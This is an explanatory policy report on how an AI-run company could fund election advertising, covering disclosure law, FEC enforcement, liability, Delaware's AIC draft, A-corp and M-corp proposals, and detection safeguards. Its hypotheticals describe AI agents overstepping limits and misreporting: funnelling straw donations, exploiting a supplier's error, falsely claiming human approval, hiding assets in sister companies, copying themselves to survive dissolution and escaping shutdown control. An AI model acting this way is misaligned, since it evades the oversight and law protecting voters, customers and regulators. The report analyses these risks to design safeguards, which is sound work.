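Some states require political spenders to trace donations through intermediaries. In 2022, more than 70% of Arizona voters backed the Voters' Right to Know Act, which applies to anyone who spends more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide campaign, or $25,000 in a smaller one. The spender must identify the original source of gifts above $5,000. A donor who passed on someone else's money must name the people or companies it came from, including every intermediary.

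The act covers only state and local campaigns, because federal law governs disclosure in federal races. Suppose Harbor Storage spends the $500,000 on the race for governor of Arizona.

The act would work well against the nonprofit and the second LLC, because each would have to disclose that its money came from Harbor Storage and the advertising group would have to publish that. Federal law doesn't require the disclosure or the publication.

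It works less well on Harbor Storage itself. The act defines original money as either a human's personal funds or business income, meaning what a company earns in its ordinary trade. If the $500,000 came from storage fees, Harbor Storage is the original source and the tracing stops there. The act requires a company's name, address, tax status and state of formation, but not its owner or decision-maker, so a company with no owner could comply in full.

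If the money came out of the $2 million the founder put in, the founder may count as the original source, and the company would then have to name the founder even after the founder had left. But Harbor Storage keeps its founder's money and its customers' fees in the same account, so the AI agent could say it spent the fees, and an accountant might not be able to disprove this.

Alaska voters approved a similar law in 2020. It treats money from wages, investments or sales as belonging to whoever earned it, and money from donations as belonging to an earlier donor. Disclosure under this law would also stop at Harbor Storage, for the same reason.

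Opponents argue that these laws expose people to harassment for supporting a cause, and that charity donors may not want their names on advertisements they never saw. They rely on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists because the state collected far more than it needed. Supporters reply that California wanted the lists for its own files, while these laws inform voters about election spending.

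Courts have mostly sided with the states so far. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to block Alaska's law. A state trial court and the Arizona Court of Appeals rejected free speech challenges to Arizona's act, and a federal judge dismissed another case. The challengers then took the state case to the Arizona Supreme Court. An ownerless company would have an unusual problem bringing such a case, because it has no members who could be harassed.

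### The FEC's record on LLCs

Even when someone suspects a straw donor, the FEC has often failed to act. In 2011 a company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC that supported Mitt Romney for president. The company was about six weeks old at the time and dissolved less than three months later. After news reports about the gift, Edward Conard, a former colleague of Romney's, came forward as the source. In 2016 the FEC's commissioners split 3–3 on this and several similar cases and closed them without penalties. The three who voted against enforcement said the law had been too unclear to justify punishing anyone.

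Conard could come forward because there was a person behind W Spann. If Harbor Storage had no owner and dissolved before anyone complained, the FEC would have no donor to question and no company to fine.

The FEC did better in a case that combined an LLC with a nonprofit. In 2012 money went through Government Integrity LLC to the American Conservative Union, which gave $1.7 million to a super PAC. The groups involved agreed to pay $350,000, a large penalty by the FEC's standards, but not until 2017, five years after the election.

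Complainants may also be expected to supply facts that public forms do not contain. In 2024 three commissioners explained why they would not pursue a complaint about nonprofits that had passed money to each other. According to the complainants, who sued, one of the commissioners' reasons was that the complainants could not give the dates on which about $3.3 million had moved. No public form contains those dates. Someone complaining about Harbor Storage's gift to a nonprofit would not know the date, the amount or the company's name.

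The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without waiting for the FEC. In 2021 a jury convicted the businessman Lev Parnas of campaign finance crimes, some involving a $325,000 gift to a super PAC in the name of a new company, Global Energy Producers LLC. Prosecutors had a human defendant, as well as his messages and bank records.

### An FEC without a quorum

The FEC has been unable to penalise anyone since May 1, 2025, when it fell below the four members it needs to make decisions. According to its chair in Broussard (2026), *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, its staff still review reports and accept complaints, and its lawyers recommend which cases to pursue. But the commission cannot write rules, issue advisory opinions or settle cases, so a complaint about Harbor Storage's $500,000 would have gone into a queue.

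That queue grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year, according to Broussard's figures, which Public Citizen reported. Greenwood wrote on December 7, 2026 that about a third of the cases were close to the five-year deadline for seeking penalties. The FEC also lost many experienced staff during the year.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. A Senate committee voted along party lines on December 1 to advance the two nominees, Republicans Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate's vote was set for December 7. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, released that day before the vote, treated the nominees as confirmed.

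Even with both nominees in place, the FEC would have two Democrats and two Republicans. It takes four votes to open an investigation, so a single commissioner could block one. Cases that split the commission 3–3 when it had six members would be no easier to resolve with four. An AI-run company with no owner would also be a new kind of case, and the commissioners who declined to punish LLC donors in 2016 did so partly because the question was new.

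A complainant can sue the FEC if it does not act on a complaint. CREW, another watchdog group, did so after the FEC failed to act on its complaint that donors had used nonprofits to send money to super PACs supporting Eric Greitens, who became governor of Missouri. If a judge finds that the FEC acted unlawfully and the FEC still does nothing, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. NOTUS quotes Lee Goodman, a former FEC chair, who considers the extra lawsuits the worst consequence of a commission without a quorum. Such a lawsuit might be the only way for an outsider to get Harbor Storage's operating agreement and the AI agent's logs, which would show who or what had chosen the candidate.

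## Who answers for a company run by AI: liability and proposed laws

If the AI agent's logs showed that Harbor Storage had broken the law, the company would be liable first, and any money collected would come first from its $2 million. Whether anyone else would have to pay, or could go to prison, depends on what the people connected with the company did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes responsibility for a company's actions as ultimately tied to identifiable humans. An ownerless company would be an exception, and lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether to allow one.

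### When owners have to pay

Limited liability protects a member from the company's debts, but not from claims about the member's own conduct. Suppose the AI agent proposes deleting the backups of customers' files to save money, and the active owner approves without asking whether the originals are safe. If customers then lose their files, they could sue the owner for negligence as well as the company, although American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

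A passive owner made no such decision, so the customers would have to argue that leaving the software unsupervised was itself careless. They would have a better case if the owner had ignored warnings, but there is no settled standard for how closely an owner must supervise an AI agent.

Courts can also "pierce the veil", which means they ignore the separation between a company and its owner and make the owner pay the company's debts. They do this rarely, mostly when an owner has mixed the company's money with their own, used the company for fraud, or left it with far too little money for the risks of its business. An owner who put only $2,000 into Harbor Storage and took out the profits every week would risk having to pay its debts, while one who put in $2 million would be fairly safe.

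Even thin funding may not be enough to make a company's owner liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court ruled that dividing a business this way did not by itself make the owner liable. The court thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

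If Harbor Storage has no members, it has no current owner to hold liable. The customers could still sue the founder for mistakes made before leaving, such as giving the agent careless instructions. If the founder took money out when the company could not cover its debts, creditors can usually recover it for several years afterwards.

| Version | Who besides the company might have to pay the customers? | Who could face prosecution for an illegal donation? |
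|---|---|---|
| Active human owner | The owner, for their own carelessness or if a court pierces the veil | The owner, if they knowingly approved it |
| Passive human owner | The owner, but the evidence of carelessness is weaker | Probably not the owner, if they knew nothing |
| No owner | The founder, for mistakes made before leaving | The founder, if they planned it |
| Foreign entity | A hidden owner, if anyone can find one | The same person, if American prosecutors can reach them |

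### Crimes that no human intended

Since 1909, federal courts have convicted corporations of crimes that their employees committed on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Most serious crimes require knowledge or intent, so prosecutors look for an employee who had that knowledge or intent. The nearest equivalent in a company run by AI is in the software's reasoning logs. These could run to millions or billions of documents, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026).

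Even the right log might not be enough to convict a company. Suppose the AI agent at the ownerless Harbor Storage pays 143 people to contribute to a candidate in their own names. The FEC could seek a civil penalty from the company without proving that anyone knew the law. A criminal conviction requires a "knowing and willful" violation, and no person at the company knew about the scheme. The agent's log might show that it had read the rule and decided to break it, but a court that regards the agent as a tool may not accept its log as proof of what the company knew. Donors who understood the scheme would be easier to prosecute than the company.

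Some offences do not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. A prosecutor could try the same approach with a passive owner of Harbor Storage, but only for the limited range of offences to which it applies, mostly in public health and safety.

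*machine organizations*, a post on LessWrong, objects that jailing an officer who is responsible only on paper would not change what a machine-run organisation does. That is true once the officer is in prison, but the threat of prison could still make such officers read the AI agent's reports or turn down the job, as long as they understand the risk.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions had already failed in Canada, so the statute probably confirms what most courts would have decided anyway.

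Under California law, Harbor Storage could not use this defence in any of its four versions, because the company used the AI agent. The model's developer could not use it either. The customers would still have to prove the rest of their claim, and a defendant could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

AB 316 also leaves limited liability unchanged. If Harbor Storage owes its customers $3 million and has only $2 million, removing one of its defences does not help them recover the remaining $1 million. A passive owner probably does not count as someone who "used" the AI, since it was the company that used it.

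### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create a new type of company for AI agents, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Businesses could form one only through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government relaxes some rules for selected businesses for a limited time and supervises the results. A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would approve each applicant. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

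An AIC has exactly one member, named in its public formation certificate, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft makes this manager "an agent of the AIC" and counts it as a person where that word refers to the manager. For these companies, that would reverse the *Restatement*'s position that a program cannot be a legal agent. The AI agent must still record every action in a signed document, and only the member can sue in the company's name. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

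The draft's company rules would allow Harbor Storage's human owner to be the member, but its sandbox rules accept applications only from "entities", a term they define to exclude individuals. The owner would therefore need a Delaware company in between, and the certificate would name that company instead of the owner.

The same definition may limit whom the AIC can deal with. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, the draft would let Harbor Storage sell storage to businesses but not to ordinary people. This limit may be meant to protect consumers, or it may be a drafting mistake.

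### Capital and the member's liability

In exchange for limited liability, the member has to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The draft doesn't specify the minimum, which the secretary of state would set.

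If the minimum were $250,000, Harbor Storage, with $2 million in cash and no debts, would meet it even after spending $500,000 on an election. A court might still find that the company has too little capital for its business, since a company that could lose $3 million worth of customers' files may need more than $2 million.

If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, customers cannot make the member pay by arguing that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent. If it was undercapitalized, they can make those arguments but must still prove them. Regardless of capitalization, the member is liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

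Two provisions of the draft conflict. Under the first, the member is not liable for the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", solely because of being the member. The second requires the member to keep the company adequately capitalized and lets creditors enforce that duty. If Harbor Storage has $2 million and owes customers $3 million, it needs more than $3.25 million in assets to comply. The customers could demand that the member pay in the missing $1.25 million, which would undo much of the limited liability. The member would rely on the first provision, and a court would have to decide which one prevails. Legislators should resolve this before passing the bill, because it determines who bears a large loss.

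The duty also protects customers only as far as the member can pay. If the member is an LLC with no other assets, the customers can enforce their claim and still get nothing.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

The draft addresses what a company run by software knows more directly than existing law does. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible human would have foreseen.

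This would settle the example of the mispriced disk drives, in which Harbor Storage's agent knowingly took advantage of a supplier's typing error. The supplier would not need to find a human who knew about the mistake. But the presumption is so broad that an AIC might count as knowing about an obscure patent or a complaint in a small newspaper, because a large AI model has learned from a substantial part of the public internet. The word "presumed" suggests that the company could try to prove otherwise, though the draft does not explain how.

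The presumptions would be less useful in criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions. The prosecution has to prove intent. A corporation on trial could make the same objection, so the draft would probably help a supplier more than a prosecutor.

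### A memberless LLC as the member

An AIC without a member dissolves immediately, and its operating agreement cannot change this. The founder of Harbor Storage therefore could not follow Bayern's construction by forming an AIC and then withdrawing. Two AICs also could not own each other, because the draft bars an AIC from being the member of another. But a Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner.

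Suppose the founder sets up a Delaware LLC, Harbor Holdings, as the AIC's member and then withdraws from it. Harbor Holdings would dissolve unless a successor joined in time. Under the AIC draft, a company's membership ends when it dissolves, so the AIC would lose its member and dissolve too. A long deadline for finding a successor might delay this, but a court could still decide later that the AIC had been without a member since the founder left. An LLC from a state with more permissive rules could not serve as the member instead, because the member has to be a Delaware company.

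Cross-ownership works better. If Harbor Holdings and a second Delaware LLC own each other, each has a member, so neither dissolves. Harbor Holdings can then be the AIC's member, which the draft's text does not prohibit. The AI agent could run all three companies.

The application process is the main obstacle. An applicant must name a human contact, disclose the legal history of its key personnel, and swear that it has the technical ability to shut the AI agent down. The founder could do all of this while still owning Harbor Holdings, then withdraw after approval. The draft regulates transfers of the AIC but not of the company that owns it. Once the founder withdrew, the AI agent would control the company responsible for shutting it down.

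Officials could still intervene, because the committee can attach conditions to an approval and the sandbox's administrator can order an AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe its member is acting against public policy. Legislators could close the gap by adding one sentence that requires the chain of ownership to end with a human who can stop the agent.

### Political spending by an AIC

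An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. Its certificate must include a reasonably detailed description of its business, and it has only the powers "necessary or convenient" for activities within that description. The draft does not mention political spending, so whether an AIC may do it depends largely on how the certificate describes its business.

If Harbor Storage's certificate mentions only online storage, the AI agent could argue that supporting candidates who favour cheap electricity is convenient for a company with data centres. An opponent could answer that $500,000 for a Senate race has little to do with storing files. If the payment is outside the stated purpose, a court could dissolve the company, and a member who knew or should have known about the payment could lose its liability protection. These penalties give a passive owner a stronger reason to pay attention than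 current federal election law does.

A founder could instead write "supporting candidates for federal office" into the certificate. That is a lawful purpose, so the company rules would not prevent it. The committee would have to approve the project first and could refuse or set a spending limit.

An AIC might also fall outside the FEC's attribution rule for LLCs, because the rule applies to companies that their home state recognises as LLCs and Delaware would be creating a separate type of company. The FEC would then have to decide whether to treat a contribution from Harbor Storage as the company's own or as its member's.

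### Public and confidential records

Unlike current Delaware law, the draft would require Harbor Storage to include "AIC" or a similar label in its name, and to state in its public certificate who its member is and that an AI agent runs the business. A voter who saw "Harbor Storage AIC" in a super PAC's report would at least know that software managed the donor. An ordinary LLC run by the same AI agent would not have to disclose this.

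The application, test reports and investigation results would not be public records, although they would contain the information outsiders most need, such as the risks the applicant identified and what happened when something went wrong. Officials could share the records with other agencies, including federal ones, and would have to publish a final report on the whole programme. That report could come up to six months after the last test ended, too late to help anyone deciding whether to do business with a particular AIC.

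Secrecy is one of the concerns in Congress. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation on October 26. The press release's headline, as republished by Targeted News Service, includes the words "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

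The bill's synopsis presents the programme as a way for businesses to test new uses of AI agents with limited access to Delaware's market. A supporter could add that software can already run an ordinary LLC, without a capital requirement or a public label, and that a supervised test would let officials learn about such companies before they become common. But the draft doesn't require existing AI-run companies to join, and a founder who wants to avoid supervision would just form an LLC.

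Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Markovic wrote in December that it had cleared a legislative subcommittee, which might refer to an informal review before introduction. Because the bill includes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a corporate category for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Under the bill, a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

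Under Argentina's draft law, even the most autonomous form of AI-run company would need a human legal representative for anything that requires a person's signature, according to legal analyses discussed in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also need a human promoter, who would be liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation.

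Delaware's draft requires an owner and a supply of capital, but the owner can be another company. Argentina's bill does not require an owner, but it puts one human's own money at risk. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as an obligation at formation. If the ownerless Harbor Storage were an Argentine company, a supplier that sold it servers during its setup could probably pursue the promoter. Customers who lost their files two years later might be able to claim only against the company's assets.

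An Argentine company could not use its new status to spend money on American elections, because US election law would treat it as a foreign national whether people or AI ran it.

### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create a type of company called the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would run and a human would own. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

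Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no contract or other act would count as the company's without a valid one. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other programs. At Harbor Storage, for example, one program might be allowed to buy drives for up to $5,000 but not to make political payments.

The certificate links each act to the company, and the registration links the company to an identifiable human. That human would not automatically pay for all harm the company causes, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented it.

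Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI agents directly, because a human owner will not know about most of an agent's decisions. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. If the company had to pay damages, its AI manager would have less to spend on its goal, so it would have a reason to obey the law even if it did not value the law in itself. It would also have a reason to share control only with programs that had the same goal, since others might take the money. Badly organised A-corps would lose their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would act as coherent units that respond to legal penalties.

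This argument requires AI agents to have lasting goals, but not to be conscious. If Harbor Storage's agent wants to sell storage for many years, a fine in 2031 would set back that goal. If its goal is to elect a senator in November 2026, it can spend everything by election day and leave nothing for a fine to take. Since FEC cases often take years, the threat of losing assets is a weak deterrent for agents that care most about an election.

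### M-corps

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute see companies run by AI mainly as a danger. They call these companies machine corporations, or M-corps, and argue that M-corps would have the rights of companies without much of the accountability. Markovic describes one of their scenarios, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves the assets that a court could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold those assets.

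This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker pretends to be many users. Here, each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that M-corps would treat fines as a cost of doing business. Suppose an illegal scheme would earn Harbor Storage $1 million and has a 20% chance of ending in a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so the scheme is profitable on average. Raising the fine to $10 million would make no difference, because the company would have only its original $2 million and the $1 million profit to lose. If the AI agent first moved $2.9 million to a sister company, the expected loss would fall to $20,000.

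A human manager can do the same calculation, but also has to consider the risk of prison. According to Hoel and Aguirre, an M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst.

Under American law, if a company moves money to a related company to keep it from creditors, a court can usually order its return. This works if the related company is in the United States and someone finds the payment in time, but it works badly if the money is in cryptocurrency or has passed through many companies in several countries.

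*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats the risk as less serious because governments create companies and can dissolve them, which it argues is already an off-switch for any AI that acts through a company. But only the jurisdiction that formed a company can dissolve it, and dissolving Harbor Storage would not delete its AI agent. If another company had the $2 million and a copy of the agent, the business could continue the next day under another name. Dissolution stops one company at a time, which is enough when companies are few and slow to create.

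### An owner or a controller

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want governments to require a responsible human in every company, including foreign companies that do business on their territory. Officials would have to be able to identify this person, who would have to actually control the company and answer for its actions. They also want a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and more liability for developers who build opaque agents. They support a registry of AI agents and suggest that new international standards against money laundering could keep M-corps out of the banking system.

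Hoel and Aguirre's proposal and the A-corp proposal both rule out a company with no human behind it. The A-corp proposal requires the human owner to be identifiable, while Hoel and Aguirre's requires the responsible human to have real control.

A supporter of A-corps could answer the copying argument by saying that each copy would need its own certificate and a human owner. Investigators could then trace a thousand sister companies to their owners. This works only if A-corps are compulsory, and Arbel and colleagues themselves argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. The requirement would also have to cover foreign companies. If a Marshall Islands company could trade in Ohio without a certificate, the AI agent would use that kind of company instead.

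Hoel and Aguirre could reply that identifying an owner does little if the owner does not know what the software is doing. Harbor Storage's passive owner would satisfy the requirement for an A-corp, and the $500,000 would still go out without any human reviewing it. A fine would come out of the company's assets, so it would have the weaknesses already described.

Supporters of A-corps can reasonably respond that an AI agent may make thousands of decisions a day, and that requiring a human to approve them all would remove most of the reason for using it. A human who approved them without reading them would be no better than a passive owner. "Real control" therefore needs a narrower definition, such as the power to stop the agent and a duty to review payments above a certain size. Under that definition, Harbor Storage's owner would have to review the company's $500,000 election payment but not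 its orders for disk drives.

Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. The first problem also affects A-corps, because an AI agent could pay someone to own one.

| Version of Harbor Storage | Delaware AIC | A-corp | Hoel and Aguirre's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
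| Active human owner | Allowed, through a Delaware company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passive human owner | Allowed, through a Delaware company | Allowed | Barred unless a human takes real control |
| No owner | Barred directly, but possible through two LLCs | Barred | Barred |
| Foreign entity with no identifiable owner | Barred as it stands | Barred | Barred |

Markovic notes that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, have also argued that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer. An AI system that can own property has something to lose in a conflict with people. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario challenges that idea, because a system that can copy itself and move its property may not expect to lose much.

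### Why capital for each company is not enough

Both Delaware's draft and the A-corp rely on companies having money to lose. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this approach fails if companies cost almost nothing to create. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), gives three reasons.

Suppose an owner stores files for 100 business customers. Each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a mistake by the AI agent, and the mistakes are independent. On average, the customers lose $1 million a year in total. For $100,000 a year, the owner could buy backups that halve the risk. The backups are worth buying because they would save the customers an average of $500,000 a year.

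First, suppose one company serves all the customers and holds $5 million. Because it can almost always pay for its mistakes, the backups save the company itself about $500,000 a year, so it buys them.

Now the owner splits the business into 100 companies with one customer each. The law requires each company to hold $50,000, so the total is still $5 million. But a customer who loses $1 million can collect from only one company, which holds $50,000. The owner's companies pay out an average of $50,000 a year instead of $1 million. The backups would save the companies $25,000 and cost $100,000, so the owner does not buy them.

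| | One company | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | $5 million | $5 million |
| Most that one injured customer can collect | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Average paid to customers each year | About $1 million | $50,000 |
| What the backups save the business each year | About $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Does the owner spend $100,000 on backups? | Yes | No |

The owner does not need to go that far. With 20 companies that each serve five customers and hold $250,000, the average payout would be about $245,000, only about a quarter of the harm. The taxi owner in *Walkovszky* used the same method with ten corporations, but each new one needed cabs and drivers. An AI agent could form a company and run a copy of itself there for a filing fee and some computing time.

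Zucca would solve this problem by adding up liability across companies under common control. An injured customer could then collect from all 100 companies, and the owner would again have a reason to buy the backups. If the group had no owner, a court would have to identify the AI agent running the companies and treat its control as common control.

Adding up liability does not solve the second problem, which is that many companies use the same AI model. Suppose that instead of independent mistakes, there is a 1% chance each year that one defect in the model destroys every customer's files at once. The average harm is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $100 million, of which the companies' combined $5 million covers 5%.

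The developer can best prevent such a defect. Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Rules often require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has some reason to avoid bad loans. If the developer kept 5% of the $95 million that the companies could not pay, its expected cost would be $47,500 a year. It would not spend $300,000 a year to remove the defect, even though that would save the customers $1 million. If it had to bear all $95 million, its expected cost would be $950,000 a year, and it would remove the defect.

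Zucca concludes that the developer should cover nearly all the losses that companies using its model cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, the developer should pay for all the harm that defects in the model cause. Developers would object that this makes them insure every business that uses their models, including careless ones. Zucca's proposal covers only harm from defects in the model, but after an accident it may be hard to tell whether the model was defective or the business gave it bad instructions.

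The third problem is that capital requirements can leave out rare harms. Insurance rules often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years, or all but one in 200. If the shared defect had a 0.4% chance of causing harm each year, or one in 250, such a rule could leave it out. The harm would still average $400,000 a year, but a company that removed the defect would have to hold as much capital as one that did not.

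Delaware's draft mostly avoids the first problem while the sandbox lasts, because a committee must approve each applicant and can refuse a group that looks like one business split into pieces. The draft does not limit how many AICs one company may own, and its capital test applies to each AIC separately. If legislators made the AIC permanent and removed the committee's review, an owner could split a business into as many AICs as it could afford. The draft's only fixed charge is an annual tax of $1,000 per company, or $100,000 a year for the 100 companies in the example. The draft has no rule on developers' liability for defects that their models share.

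## Safeguards that would detect or limit AI-directed spending

A court might not fine Harbor Storage until years after an election, when the $500,000 has already paid for advertisements. Other safeguards could work earlier. Some would detect AI-directed spending by letting outsiders find out that an AI agent chose a payment or that no human approved it. Others would limit it by blocking or capping the payment or requiring a human to decide. Detection alone leaves the payment lawful, and a limit alone may stop one payment without anyone learning that software runs the company.

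### Identifiers and registries

An identifier for an AI agent is a code attached to the agent's actions that other people can look up. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the firm that deployed it. Later that year, Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, be given identifiers. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the whole class. They thought identifiers were most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions.

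Suppose Harbor Storage's AI agent attaches an identifier to every instruction it sends the bank. An investigator could use it to look up the developer, the host and the user, but the user is Harbor Storage LLC. The investigator would then need a register that names a human. Markovic describes a registry, supported by Hoel and Aguirre, in which identifiers like licence plates would tie each agent to a human supervisor. An ownerless Harbor Storage would have nobody to enter as supervisor, and a passive owner could register truthfully and still never look at what the agent does.

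One payment may also involve many instances. One might research the candidates on Monday, another choose a recipient on Tuesday, and a third send the money on Wednesday. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. It suggests linking the two so that an agent's home system can confirm that the agent exists. An investigator would need those links and the company's logs to connect the research to the payment.

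Developers and hosts would probably issue the identifiers, while banks and advertising platforms would ask for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a business dealing only with AI agents could insist on an identifier, but that this is harder for a business with other customers too. Licence plates work partly because a police officer can see when a car doesn't have one. But banks have many human customers, and a payment instruction without an identifier looks like one that a human typed.

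An AI agent could therefore avoid the system by logging in with the owner's password. It could also use a stolen identifier, a risk that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which the FBI investigates AI agents that broke into a defence contractor's network. One agent had identified itself only by a model name and build number, and nobody claims it. Identifiers would also put lawful users at risk, since attackers could use them to target particular agents and the people behind them.

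A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

### An extra line on political filings

The FEC could ask, for each large payment, whether software chose the recipient or the amount and which human, if any, approved it. Harbor Storage would answer on Form 5 if it bought its own advertisements. If Harbor Storage gave to a super PAC instead, the super PAC would have to get the answers from the company, much as super PACs already get attribution details from some LLCs. Congress would probably have to act first, because the federal statute lists what these reports must contain.

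An honest company could complete this line in a few minutes. A passive owner would have to admit to not reviewing the payment, start reviewing payments, or lie under penalty of perjury. An ownerless company could truthfully answer that no human approved the payment, which voters can't learn from any current form. But if its AI agent falsely claimed that someone had, no human would have committed perjury. The line would also not cover a gift to a nonprofit's general work, since the public never sees that donor's name.

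Broadcasters already collect similar information. When a group other than a campaign buys time for an advertisement about a federal candidate, federal law requires the station to publish the buyer's name, a contact person, and a list of the buyer's chief executives or directors. An ownerless Harbor Storage would have trouble providing that list. The rule does not cover advertisements on websites.

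Any new disclosure rule is likely to be challenged in court. In November 2026, 81% of Michigan voters approved Proposal 2, part of which would require groups that run "issue ads" to register and disclose their finances if the ads mention a candidate. These groups currently avoid disclosure by leaving out certain election-related wording. On December 2 a federal judge blocked that part of the proposal for at least four weeks and doubted that it was constitutional (Schuster 2026, *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan 'money out of politics' law*). Asking a company two questions about a payment it must already report is a much smaller demand, so it would probably be easier to defend.

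### Payment patterns

Banks already monitor for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to FinCEN. Donation platforms screen for fraud, and blockchain analysts trace cryptocurrency between addresses. All of them could look for signs that software is making the payments, such as payments at every hour of the night or hundreds of gifts a few seconds apart.

The measured detection rates come from related problems:

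- Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, tried to distinguish bots from humans among about 270 addresses, roughly half of each. Their best classifier was right 83% of the time.
- Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, looked for illicit transactions. Their best model found about two-thirds of them, and more than 95% of the transactions it flagged really were illicit. Its performance collapsed after a large dark web market closed and the patterns changed.
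- In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 American banks. In a year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports.

An accuracy of 83% would be far too low for political payments, because people direct most of them. Suppose AI agents direct 1,000 of every million donations, and a classifier correctly identifies 83% of each kind. It would catch 830 of the AI-directed donations, but it would also flag 169,830 of the others. Only about one in 200 flagged donations would be AI-directed, and somebody would have to investigate the other flagged donations or wrongly block them.

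Even a perfect bot detector could not show whether Harbor Storage's owner approved a payment, because software sends approved and unapproved payments in the same way. Payment patterns are more useful for finding groups, such as fifty new companies that all give to one super PAC in the same hour. But each bank may see only a few of those companies, and an AI agent could easily add random delays and vary the amounts.

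### Human sign-off

A law could require a named human to approve every political payment by a company. US federal law has a similar rule for political committees, which may spend only with authorisation from their treasurer or someone the treasurer designates. In the United Kingdom, a company generally needs its members' approval to give more than £5,000 a year to political causes, and directors who pay without it are personally liable to repay the money.

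Under a rule like the British one, an ownerless Harbor Storage could not make the payment, because it has no members to approve it. A passive owner would at least have to sign something. But members of a British company can approve a general budget up to four years ahead without naming the recipients, so an owner could sign once in 2026 and know nothing about the AI agent's choices in 2028.

The rule should therefore require human approval of the recipient, the total and the dates, but not of every advertisement, since an online campaign may place thousands a day. A human could choose the candidate and the budget and leave the remaining decisions to the software.

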